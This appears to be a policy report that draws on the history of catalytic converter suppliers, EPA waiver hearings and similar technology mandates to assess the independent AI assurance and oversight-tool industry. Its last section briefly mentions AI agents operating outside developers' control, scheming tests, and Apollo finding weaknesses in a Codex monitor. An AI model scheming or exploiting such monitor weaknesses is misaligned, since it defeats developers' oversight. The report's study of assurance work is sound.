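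Later in 1972 Engelhard announced that a converter had met the standards for the full 50,000 miles. Ford repeated its objections to the fuel and oil, and added that the test was invalid because Engelhard had not followed the EPA's driving cycle exactly. An easier cycle can expose the catalyst to less heat and wear. Ford's objection to the fuel also had merit. The EPA's rule for unleaded gasoline, issued in January 1973, allowed up to 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, with a goal of 0.03 on average, so a test on cleaner fuel could overstate how well a converter would perform on commercial gasoline.

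By then Ford had contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters for the 1975 to 1977 model years from Engelhard, while telling the regulator that nobody had proved the technology. This was not necessarily dishonest, because an automaker has to order parts long before it can be sure they will work. But the contract made it harder to believe that Ford thought converters would never work.

The four American applicants challenged the refusal in court. On February 10, 1973, Judge Leventhal's court sent their applications back to the EPA. The court let the agency rely on predictions if it could show in detail that its method was reasonable and reliable. It also required a high degree of confidence that automakers could meet the standards, because it thought wrongly refusing a delay was more dangerous than wrongly granting one. After this ruling, one supplier's encouraging road test was weak evidence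 unless the EPA could connect it to the cars each automaker planned to sell.

### How the EPA weighed the suppliers' evidence

The EPA opened a second round of hearings on March 12, 1973, with American Motors now among the applicants. In his decision of April 11, which the Senate Committee on Public Works printed in full, Ruckelshaus separated three questions that the automakers had tended to treat as one: whether prototypes could pass the official tests, whether factories could produce enough of the cars, and whether the converters would work when customers drove them.

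The automakers' position on the first question had weakened a great deal. They all still said that catalysts could not yet meet the 1975 standards, but Ford and GM now wanted to introduce catalysts in California, while Chrysler opposed using them on any 1975 cars. The best evidence that the standards were achievable now came from GM rather than a catalyst company. Of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three still met the standards and two more nearly did.

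EPA staff then estimated what share of each company's sales could pass. They adjusted the test results of cars that had used outdated parts or the wrong fuel, and ran 250,000 calculations to allow for variation between cars and between tests. They reported only results in which they had 95% confidence. GM could meet the standards with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. The industry total was at least 66%, which Ruckelshaus did not think would satisfy basic demand for new cars.

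He was less impressed by the automakers' warnings that converters would fail on the road. Companies claimed failure rates of 10% to 20%, and Chrysler reported rates of up to 40% in its testing. But the companies often counted any physical damage as a failure. EPA staff compared five melted or cracked catalysts from Ford's test fleet with 14 undamaged ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. Walker Manufacturing, which made the metal canisters, said it would guarantee that a melting catalyst could not burn through them.

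Production was the deciding question in the case. More than ten million cars would need catalysts in the first year, and neither the car companies nor the catalyst companies had much experience mass-producing them. GM said it was ordering machinery to make a part that engineers were still developing. Ford said it had found two to three times as many ways for production to go wrong with catalysts as with other new components.

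Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted these fears if automakers alone had expressed them. But Walker strongly echoed them, and the chemical company W. R. Grace echoed them more mildly. Engelhard, Corning, Universal Oil Products and other suppliers were more confident about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Ruckelshaus gave this testimony weight because encouraging a delay was "against the financial interest of the catalyst companies".

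This reasoning was sound for a company like Engelhard, which had no other automotive products to protect. It was weaker for Walker, the supplier that agreed most strongly with the automakers, because Walker had other business with them to lose. A Walker manager had told the grand jury in the smog case that the company worked on pollution controls partly to keep its position as a muffler supplier.

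Ruckelshaus was more sceptical when suppliers' testimony matched their commercial interests. Engelhard, Corning, Universal Oil Products and others warned that using catalysts on only some cars would raise the price of the parts, because they could not run their factories at full scale. He noted that the same witnesses thought smaller or existing factories might reduce or eliminate the increase. Ford and GM said the increase would add no more than $45 to the price of a car.

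The National Academy of Sciences had also issued a new report. It now expected a substantial number of cars with catalysts to pass the official tests and thought industry could produce enough of them, but it doubted that they would stay within the limits in everyday use. A majority of its committee considered a one-year delay prudent.

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension, but he replaced the 1975 limits with two sets of interim standards. The California set was strict enough to require catalysts on all new passenger cars sold there, about 10% of national sales. He expected automakers to meet the national set on most models without catalysts. Splitting the standards this way would give every company experience of producing converters without risking a shutdown of the whole industry.

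| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal standard for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original standard for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim standard for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |

The suppliers lost the argument over the date but got most of their market. GM chose to put converters on all its 1975 cars. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third, according to Dexter.

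### Did Chrysler punish Engelhard?

At the 1973 hearings, Engelhard accused Chrysler of dropping it for contradicting the automakers, and Chrysler denied the charge. The EPA could grant Chrysler a suspension only if it found that the company had acted in good faith, so the agency subpoenaed six volumes of additional documents and held two more days of hearings.

Ruckelshaus set out his findings in an appendix to his decision. In May 1972, the month of his first refusal, Engelhard was Chrysler's first choice among makers of honeycomb catalysts. Chrysler used Engelhard's product in all nine of its long-distance honeycomb tests and told the EPA that the results were close to the 1975 standards. On September 15, however, it signed a letter of intent with Universal Oil Products, whose honeycomb it had never tested on a car. When Chrysler began testing that honeycomb on cars in December, two of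 the first three catalysts failed catastrophically, and it blamed the engines.

Chrysler offered four technical and commercial reasons for its choice:

- Universal Oil Products made unusually heat-resistant alumina beads and might be able to coat a honeycomb with the same material.
- It was more willing than Engelhard to share what it knew.
- Engelhard had been slow to provide samples of its newest catalyst.
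- Engelhard insisted on supplying 65% of Chrysler's needs, while Universal Oil Products would accept 40%.

Ruckelshaus thought some of these points had merit but that even together they were far from enough to explain the decision. He found price a more persuasive explanation. Chrysler's purchasing department had picked the lowest bidder from a list of acceptable companies, which saved about $5 a car. In March 1973 Chrysler gave Universal Oil Products all its business, saving about another $7 a car on the 40% of production for which it had still been considering other suppliers.

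A cheaper bid does not rule out retaliation. Engelhard and Chrysler gave different accounts under oath of a meeting on September 22, 1972. Ruckelshaus considered Engelhard's version more probable, partly because handwritten notes from Chrysler's side recorded a statement similar to the one Engelhard's representatives remembered. Dexter writes that Ruckelshaus suggested Chrysler might have committed perjury, but in the decision itself Ruckelshaus allowed that the witnesses may simply have remembered the same statement differently. He concluded that the record was not enough to determine whether Engelhard's testimony had materially influenced Chrysler.

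He had other reasons to doubt Chrysler's good faith. In each of the previous three years, the company had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM. Relative to sales, it spent about a third as much. He still found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the good-faith requirement. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put many of its employees out of work, so he would not make one unless he was very certain.

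The penalty was so severe that the EPA could hardly use it, which left suppliers with little protection if a customer retaliated. Engelhard could survive the loss of Chrysler because it had other buyers, and it went on to supply Ford, GM and six foreign automakers. A company with only one or two possible customers would have taken a much larger risk by testifying.

### The 1976 Volvo and the 1977 amendments

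The next argument about feasibility was over nitrogen oxides. By 1976, delays by the EPA and Congress had pushed the original limits on all three pollutants back to the 1978 model year. The EPA granted one of these delays in early 1975 because of fears that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulfates, a danger that never materialised. Automakers argued that the original limits were impossible to meet, and Congress was considering postponing them to 1985 and perhaps dropping the nitrogen oxide requirement.

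On June 2, 1976, the California Air Resources Board announced test results for a 1977 Volvo with the three-way system. The figures below are averages for four cars and include an allowance for deterioration over 50,000 miles.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo with three-way converter | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Original federal limits, by then due in 1978 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
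| California limits for 1977 | 0.41 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Federal limits for 1976 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |

The Volvo emitted less than half the nitrogen oxides that the strictest limit allowed. It also averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, better than the dirtier 1976 Volvos on sale in other states and above the federal target of 20 for 1980. This undercut the argument that cleaner cars had to use more fuel.

Howard Freers, Ford's chief of car engineering, called the board's announcement "half a press release". Critics pointed out that California's test procedure was less demanding than the EPA's and that owners would have to replace the sensor every 15,000 miles. The fuel injection system also cost $150 more than a carburetor. The board responded to fears of a rhodium shortage by saying that an effective catalyst could use the metals in the proportions in which mines produce them. The most serious objection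 was that the system might not work well on engines larger than the Volvo's four-cylinder. The first three-way systems that Saab, Ford and GM sold were also on four-cylinder cars. The test proved that a small car could meet the limits, but it did not show how soon a manufacturer of large cars could meet them across its whole range.

California's regulators recommended that Congress tighten the limits gradually, reaching 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides in 1981, rather than impose the strictest limits at once. Governor Jerry Brown wrote to Congress in support. In the year of the recommendation, suppliers founded their own trade association, the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association, but its part in the debate is unclear. Dexter attributes the public pressure for strict limits to California's officials.

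In the summer of 1977 Congress chose a schedule between California's proposal and what the automakers had hoped for. It kept the original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but postponed them. For nitrogen oxides it allowed 2 grams per mile through 1980 and 1 gram from 1981, instead of 0.4. The 1981 limit was almost six times what the Volvo had emitted. The suspension clause had given a supplier's proof legal weight with the EPA, but Congress was free to consider cost, fuel and the automakers' objections.

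## How much did suppliers matter, and where did the pattern fail?

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American cars emit over 99% less pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967. Independent suppliers deserve part of the credit, because they developed the core of the catalytic converter and helped show that it could work. But some automakers had their own reasons to adopt it, and the law was unusually hard to escape. Airbags also had willing suppliers but took far longer to reach most cars.

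### Automakers with reasons of their own

In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 standards without a catalytic converter. The engine, called the CVCC, used a stratified charge, with a fuel-rich mixture at the top of the cylinder and a leaner one below. This let the fuel burn more completely and left less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust. Ford and Chrysler bought licences to make it. When they asked Congress in late 1973 to freeze the 1974 standards for several years, the engine they had licensed was evidence that stricter standards could be met.

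People who doubted the automakers could therefore point to a rival automaker as well as to Engelhard. But the catalyst companies were still needed. Complete combustion produces high temperatures, which create nitrogen oxides. Dexter judged that engines like Honda's could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without add-on devices that might severely impair them. In 1978 Honda was still the only company selling cars with the CVCC engine.

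GM changed its position during 1973. In the spring its chairman, Richard Gerstenberg, said he was "dismayed" by the interim standards, according to Time. By the end of the year GM officials were telling Congress that converters were ready for the 1975 models and would save enough fuel to repay their $150 price. Because a converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, engineers could go back to tuning the engine for efficiency. This mattered a lot to GM because its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American manufacturer's, and the Arab oil embargo was making gasoline scarce and expensive.

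GM also wanted to recover the large sum it had spent on converters. Dexter cites a Business Week report that GM planned to fit them to some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the standards. Chrysler, by contrast, told Congress that converters would raise costs without saving fuel or reducing pollution. In 1974 Congress left the interim standards in place.

GM's testimony probably counted for more than any catalyst maker's, since nobody could accuse the largest automaker of not understanding car production. But GM's converters contained Engelhard's catalyst, so an outside firm had helped create the investment that GM was now defending. GM had also become a supplier itself, selling complete converters to American Motors.

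The three-way converter needed a carmaker willing to adopt it first. Swedish wages were soaring and the krona was rising against the dollar, which made Volvos and Saabs expensive in the United States. Both companies marketed their cars as technically superior, and Dexter concludes that they adopted the three-way system to defend their American sales. Motor Trend observed that a small foreign manufacturer like Volvo could not expect to influence Congress. GM and Ford had the resources to adopt the system but no pressing reason to do so first. Saab hoped to sell 4,000 cars with the three-way system in the first year, about half its American sales for the 1976 model year.

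Dexter still thinks that nobody would have adopted the three-way system without the initiative of the catalyst makers, and he noticed that the two main ones helped in different ways. Engelhard was large, profitable and secure in its other businesses, so it could contradict automakers in public. Universal Oil Products was smaller and less secure. In 1975 a company that owed it money went bankrupt, leaving it so short of cash that it became a subsidiary of another firm. It helped by being a dependable supplier that automakers liked to deal with. Dexter attributes the overall result to a "fortuitous mix of circumstances", so it may be hard to repeat.

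### How hard the law was to escape

In *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), Gerard and Lave compared the emission standards with the airbag mandate, the federal rule that required passive restraints in new cars. They argue that how a government implements a mandate strongly affects whether firms develop the technology and whether it spreads. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave attributed the difference between the two cases to credibility in an earlier paper. Congress had written the emission deadlines into law, so any long delay required a new Act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which ran the airbag rule, could postpone it without asking Congress.

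An automaker that broke the emission standards faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car, according to Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*. Most new cars cost less than that. A company that sold a million violating cars could have owed $10 billion.

The government repeatedly delayed or relaxed its emissions standards. The EPA suspended the 1975 standards, Congress postponed them again, and the EPA later excused about a third of the gasoline cars of 1981 and 1982 from the full carbon monoxide limit. But the interim limits were still much tighter than those of 1974, so an automaker could not avoid new equipment by waiting. This flexibility may have helped, because the EPA could enforce a moderate limit without closing Chrysler.

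The airbag rule gave carmakers more ways to avoid installing the technology. In October 1971 NHTSA accepted an alternative that Ford preferred, an interlock that stopped the car from starting until people had fastened their seat belts. GM put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the parts maker Eaton, and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 cars. It sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags before it gave up. NHTSA cancelled its rule in 1981 and restored it in 1984, after insurers including State Farm won a case in the Supreme Court.

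The same automakers faced both rules and could buy both devices from outside suppliers, so the presence of suppliers cannot explain why converters spread so much faster than airbags. Lee and colleagues call the pair close to a natural experiment, but they doubt that credibility fully explains the difference. They think Gerard and Lave assume that automakers had suitable technology for both rules by the mid-1970s. A company may be able to sell an airbag that is not ready for every car, and GM and Ford dropped theirs partly because of a controversy over the danger to people sitting out of position.

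Another difference is that GM fitted a converter to every 1975 car but sold the airbag as an option. With only two cases and at least three differences between them, nobody can say how much of the gap came from the law, but the comparison does show that a willing supplier is not enough.

### What patents reveal about who invented

Patents are the best available measure of who did the inventing. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, found 2,098 successful US patent applications on car emission control that companies filed from 1970 to 1998. They searched abstracts for combinations of seven keywords, such as "catalysts" and "exhausts", and also searched the relevant patent classes. They then read the abstracts to remove inventions for other purposes, such as catalysts for power stations.

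Suppliers account for 1,153 of the patents and automakers for 954, which together slightly exceed the total. Five companies (Toyota, Ford, GM, Nissan and Honda) produced 84% of the automakers' patents. The ten leading suppliers produced only 42% of the suppliers' patents, which means many more suppliers than automakers were inventing.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether patenting rose with the strictness of the law. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car in the previous year, and let its effect differ across seven periods. Higher costs were associated with more patenting in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two most demanding laws. They found no such link in the 1980s, when the limits hardly changed.

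Both suppliers and automakers responded to the laws. Their yearly patent totals rose and fell closely together, with a correlation of 0.92. This is evidence against the idea that suppliers invented while automakers stalled, but it does not rule out stalling, because a company can patent a device and still delay selling it.

Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010), in *Forcing technological change*, concluded that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s but that automakers gradually took the lead. They drew on patents, expert interviews, engineering papers and learning curves. Lee and Veloso (2008), in *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty*, sorted patents into those on components, such as a better catalyst, and those on architecture, meaning how the components work together. Suppliers dominated the component patents and automakers led on architecture. When new regulation made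 the future uncertain, suppliers moved further into architecture, and their knowledge overlapped more with the automakers'.

The automakers' rise makes sense given what engineers had to solve next. Adjusting for overall car patenting, Lee and colleagues found that catalyst patents peaked in 1973 and patents on electronic control of the fuel mixture peaked in 1976. An outside firm can improve a catalyst in its own laboratory, but electronic control has to suit a particular engine, which the automaker knows best.

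The statistical link between law and invention is less secure than it looks. When Lee and colleagues compared emission and safety patents, they used much the same emission patents but estimated a single effect of cost for the whole period, and found no significant link. They argue that the quiet 1980s diluted the average, and note that patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and early 1990s even after they controlled for other factors. But anything else peculiar to those years, such as the oil crises or cheaper electronics, could have contributed to the extra patenting.

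The same comparison, based on 6,357 safety patents, did show a link between cost and patenting for airbags, but not for seat belts. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that market demand, rather than regulation, led automakers to offer airbags again in the late 1980s. The evidence is weak, because average equipment costs can rise when automakers fit more airbags, whatever their reason.

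Patent counts also give Bagley's extrusion die, which made it possible to mass-produce ceramic honeycombs, the same weight as a small change to a bracket. They could overstate the suppliers' share, because companies keep some inventions secret, and a supplier that sells the same part to rival automakers may have more reason to patent it than an automaker that uses the part itself. Patents also don't show who proved that a device worked, who risked money on a factory or who argued for the rule. Those contributions matter as much to this question as invention does, and the hearings and company records are better evidence of them.

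### Power-station scrubbers

A scrubber removes sulfur dioxide from a power station's exhaust gas, usually by spraying it with a slurry of lime or limestone. Electric utilities had little experience with this kind of chemistry, so they bought scrubbers from companies such as Babcock & Wilcox, Combustion Engineering and Research-Cottrell. Early models clogged and corroded. In 1974 American Electric Power, one of the largest utilities, ran newspaper advertisements attacking scrubbers.

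Scrubbers then improved quickly. Commercially viable models, which removed around 90% of the sulfur, appeared in about 1980 according to Johnson, who credits the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Lee and colleagues cite research by Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, who instead credit the 1970 law and the standards for new power stations that followed in 1971. They also cite work by Popp, who found that these rules led to research that made compliance cheaper.

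Of the three further cases here, this one most resembles the converter. The utilities said the equipment did not work, specialist vendors had a reason to make it work, and legal pressure continued. The equipment could also be added to the end of an existing process. According to the law review article *Radical Technology-Forcing*, industry met nearly all the first round of pollution standards, and most of the second, by adding existing technology to the "end of the pipe". An outside firm can supply such a device without redesigning its customer's whole operation.

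The article's assessment of what the law achieved is less favorable than Johnson's. The article argues that air-quality rules could have forced engineers to find new approaches, but that states did not set strict enough limits and companies came to expect extensions. So vendors may be better at helping an industry clean up what it already does than at pushing it to do something else.

### California's zero-emission vehicles

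In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of the cars that the seven largest automakers sold in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. No add-on device could meet this target. In practice it meant electric cars, which needed much better batteries.

Outside battery companies existed, including Ovonic in Michigan, which had a promising nickel-metal hydride battery. But Ovonic made its car batteries through a joint venture that GM controlled, so it was poorly placed to contradict the automakers. The automakers were also largely right. In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised the board that advanced batteries would not be available in commercial quantities by 1998, and in 1996 the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. Late in 1996 GM began leasing its first modern electric car, the EV1, which had lead-acid batteries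 and a range of less than 100 miles.

The mandate did change how the industry worked. *The electric vehicle patent data as indicators of technological development*, a study of US patents, found that carmakers formed links with competitors, outside firms and inventors to develop electric cars. This was unusual for them, and the study attributes it to how different the technology was from their own. Lee and colleagues also credit the mandate with encouraging very clean hybrid cars.

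Lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold in 1991 for consumer electronics, eventually made electric cars practical. Car catalysts also came from other industries, but they were much further along when their mandate arrived. Engelhard's catalysts were already cleaning the exhaust of working forklifts by 1970. In 1990 nobody was selling a battery that came close to what an ordinary car needed, and suppliers could not have closed that gap in eight years, even with a profit motive.

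### The table saw that detects a finger

In 1999 Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw that stops when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on its blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal, and a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth, which stops the blade within about five thousandths of a second. Gass could not get the major saw makers to adopt the invention. He and his partners set up a company, SawStop, and in 2003 petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, to require this kind of protection on all table saws.

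The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Its performance standard would allow the spinning blade to cut a test probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres when the probe moves into it at one metre per second. At the end of 2024, more than 21 years after the petition, the commission had not issued a final rule.

SawStop had invented the device, sold working saws since 2004, built up production and lobbied for the rule, but its patents were a major obstacle. Other manufacturers argued that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly, and its dispute with Bosch supported their argument. Bosch had introduced a saw that protected the user by dropping the blade below the table. SawStop sued for patent infringement and in 2017 won an order banning imports of the saw. In 2024 SawStop offered to give the public one key patent once a rule took effect, but it held many others.

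The legal setting for table saws was also weaker. Congress had given the EPA a numerical standard and a deadline, but the commission had neither for table saws. The commission must also rely on a voluntary industry standard if that would reduce the risk enough and most firms would follow it. Saw makers who opposed the rule lost little by waiting. Catalyst makers never had to persuade anyone to create a mandate, because Congress had passed the 1970 law before most of them testified.

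### When a supplier's interest does harm

A supplier that profits from a rule has a reason to exaggerate how well its product works. The four exhaust devices that California certified in 1964 were probably not ready for ordinary drivers, but automakers never fitted them, so certifying them did little harm. Such a mistake does more harm when the product is already in millions of cars.

The Japanese company Takata was one of a few large makers of airbag inflators, the metal canisters in which a propellant burns to fill the bag. It used ammonium nitrate, a cheap propellant that can deteriorate after years of heat and humidity. Deteriorated propellant burns too fast, and in some cars it burst the canister and sprayed metal fragments at the people inside. These explosions killed more than two dozen people in the United States. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving automakers false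 test data over about 15 years, and it filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

By then US law required airbags in new cars, so automakers could not leave them out while they looked for a better inflator. American recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators. Other manufacturers could not make replacements fast enough, and many owners waited a long time for repairs. The airbag mandate guaranteed a market for inflators and made a shortage much harder to manage, though it did not cause Takata's fraud. Competition helped in one respect, because a rival, Autoliv, had examined ammonium nitrate, declined to use it, and could supply some of the replacements.

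The converter also made carmakers dependent on platinum producers. Dexter warned in 1979, as pressure for sanctions against South Africa was growing, that only South Africa and the Soviet Union had enough platinum-group metals to supply the American car industry. Ford could choose among several catalyst makers, but all the platinum in American converters came from the same two mining companies.

Patents can create a similar bottleneck, as SawStop's did for table saws. Engelhard avoided this by licensing its catalyst patent for free, which also took away a good argument against the standards.

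Regulators can also favour one product without naming it, as the EPA's interim standards favoured converters. According to Dexter, Chrysler was working on an alternative, a "lean-burn" engine that used electronic spark timing to run on 18 parts of air to one of fuel. Chrysler had planned to put the engine in 200,000 cars for 1976 but cut that to 65,000, and some observers suspected the regulations were the reason. The engine could not have met the coming nitrogen oxide limits by itself, so converters may have been the better choice anyway. Dexter left open whether the success of converters had held back something better.

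Power stations are a clearer example. A new station could meet the 1971 standard without a scrubber by burning low-sulfur western coal. The rules that followed the 1977 amendments made every new coal-fired station remove a share of the sulfur, whatever coal it burned. Producers of high-sulfur eastern coal supported the change because it took away much of their western competitors' advantage. Scrubber makers gained customers who could have met the old limit more cheaply without scrubbers.

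### Conditions to check

These cases are few, and most are famous because they went very well or very badly, so they can suggest conditions but not prove them. Independent suppliers seem to have helped most under the eight conditions below. Each comes with a question about a rule that would require frontier developers to use better oversight methods.

1. Regulated firms could not comply by adjusting what they already did. Automakers met California's exhaust standard on their 1966 models by retuning the engines and, in most cases, adding air pumps, so the catalyst makers sold nothing. Could developers satisfy the rule with the tests they already run?

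2. Delay was hard to get. Automakers needed Congress to postpone the emission standards for long, but only NHTSA to postpone the airbag rule. Who can postpone the AI rule, and must they justify it in public?

3. The technology already worked somewhere. Catalysts had cleaned forklift exhaust for years before 1970, whereas no battery on sale in 1990 suited an ordinary car. Has anyone used the oversight method successfully on a system as capable as those the rule covers?

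4. Outsiders could do most of the work without the regulated firm's inside knowledge. This was true of catalysts and scrubbers, and much less true of electronic engine control. Can an outside company build and test the oversight tool without the developer's models, data and staff, or does it have a secure right to use them?

5. At least one supplier could afford to lose a customer. Engelhard could contradict Chrysler because it had other businesses and other buyers. How much of an assessor's or toolmaker's income comes from the developers it might have to contradict?

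6. Some regulated firm gained by moving early. GM wanted to save fuel and recover its investment, and Volvo and Saab wanted to protect their American sales. Would any developer win customers or hurt its rivals by complying first?

7. Buyers had a choice of suppliers. Engelhard's free licences kept the market for catalysts open, while SawStop's patents gave opponents a reason to resist the rule. Could more than one company supply what the rule requires, and on what terms?

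8. Somebody other than the supplier checked the evidence. California's regulators tested the Volvo, and EPA staff reanalysed the automakers' and suppliers' data, but Takata's customers relied on false reports for years. Who, apart from the developer and the company selling the tool, can test whether it works?

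## What independent AI assurance and oversight-tool industry exists now?

An independent AI assurance industry exists in late 2026, but only a small part of it works on frontier models. Market figures tend to combine three kinds of business. Assessors examine the most capable models and the companies that train them. Toolmakers sell software for testing, monitoring or interpreting AI systems. Business auditors check how banks, drug companies and other companies use AI. Some organisations belong to more than one group, but the groups have different customers, so a boom in bank audits would do little to help assessors examine frontier models.

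### Assessors of frontier models

The best-known assessor is METR, an American nonprofit. It studies advanced AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds pay for almost all of this work, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a little more. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though the companies let it use their models for free. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at between 21 and 50 in January 2026. In November its website listed 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff.

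METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Early in 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside a frontier developer might operate outside the company's control. METR's *Why donate?* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in the assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal model and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included confidential details only if the companies had approved them.

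In the autumn, assessors began working inside the developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside organisations for a pilot. The access looked much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

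Apollo Research, which hires in London and San Francisco, tests whether AI models deceive people or secretly work against their developers, which it calls scheming. It had about 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, when it changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that as a nonprofit it would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. Investors led by the venture fund 50Y paid for its expansion into products, while philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. Apollo also reserved two board seats for directors who may put its mission ahead of other considerations.

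OpenAI regularly partners with independent evaluators. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 for OpenAI's July 2026 system card, the developer's own report on the model. Apollo has committed six people to work inside OpenAI for four months in the November pilot, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people would have been about a third of Apollo's staff at the start of the year. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

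Accenture, a much larger consulting company, entered the business in September. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Accenture's main work in AI is helping businesses and governments use it, so unlike METR or Apollo, it does not depend on frontier assessments to survive.

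Apart from Accenture, the same few names keep appearing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes as outside testers of its models. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors founded in December 2025, has twelve members. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them share staff, board members and donors from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk. These ties raise concerns about capacity as well as independence, because several assessors could shrink at once if a few donors changed their priorities.

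### Companies that sell oversight tools

Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use their platform at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developers intend. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

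Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. No sale took place, so the figure is only a rough guide to Goodfire's value. If the report is right, a frontier developer valued an outside company's oversight technology highly, and that company chose to stay independent. The battery company Ovonic was in a weaker position because GM controlled its car-battery venture.

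Two of the assessors also have products. Transluce offers Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents. Apollo is developing Watcher, which Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes as a monitoring tool for coding agents. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says Apollo's monitors look for scheming and for immediate problems, such as an agent leaking passwords or exceeding its instructions. Apollo also tests developers' own monitors. It ran a pilot with Anthropic, and in September 2026 it attacked a monitor for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and found weaknesses that Apollo and OpenAI are now working to fix.

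Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that tools for monitoring and controlling AI agents would have a large market, because he expects companies to deploy hundreds of billions of agents. He wants Apollo to build only products that would also help with much more capable systems, so that improving a product for a customer advances frontier safety.

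If he is right, ordinary companies that use coding agents could pay for oversight research that frontier developers later adopt. Engelhard's catalysts were similarly used on forklifts before cars, but forklift sales alone could not have justified the research. Apollo could face the same problem if businesses mainly want to stop agents from leaking passwords, which does not require a tool that can catch a highly capable model hiding its intentions.

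Computer security companies are a larger source of tools. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that the number of AI security providers in the UK rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one. These providers protect AI systems from theft, manipulation and misuse, and their most common service is penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system. Of the 50 providers surveyed, 30% had at least 250 employees, so this trade has larger firms than frontier assessment does.

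In the same survey, 70% of AI security providers said more demand from clients would encourage them to expand their services, and 51% said legislation would. Their skills are useful for checking whether a developer can keep its model from being stolen, but less obviously useful for checking whether the model is deceiving its developer, which is what METR and Apollo mostly study.

### Auditors of ordinary business AI

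The third group works mainly for companies that use AI rather than those that train frontier models. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, sells a service that examines a client's algorithms, models and data to verify that an AI system performs as intended. Resaro, a specialist firm, divides AI assurance into three parts in *Mapping the AI Assurance Ecosystem*: how an organisation manages AI, how the system works, and what effects it has. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance and may not check how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary.

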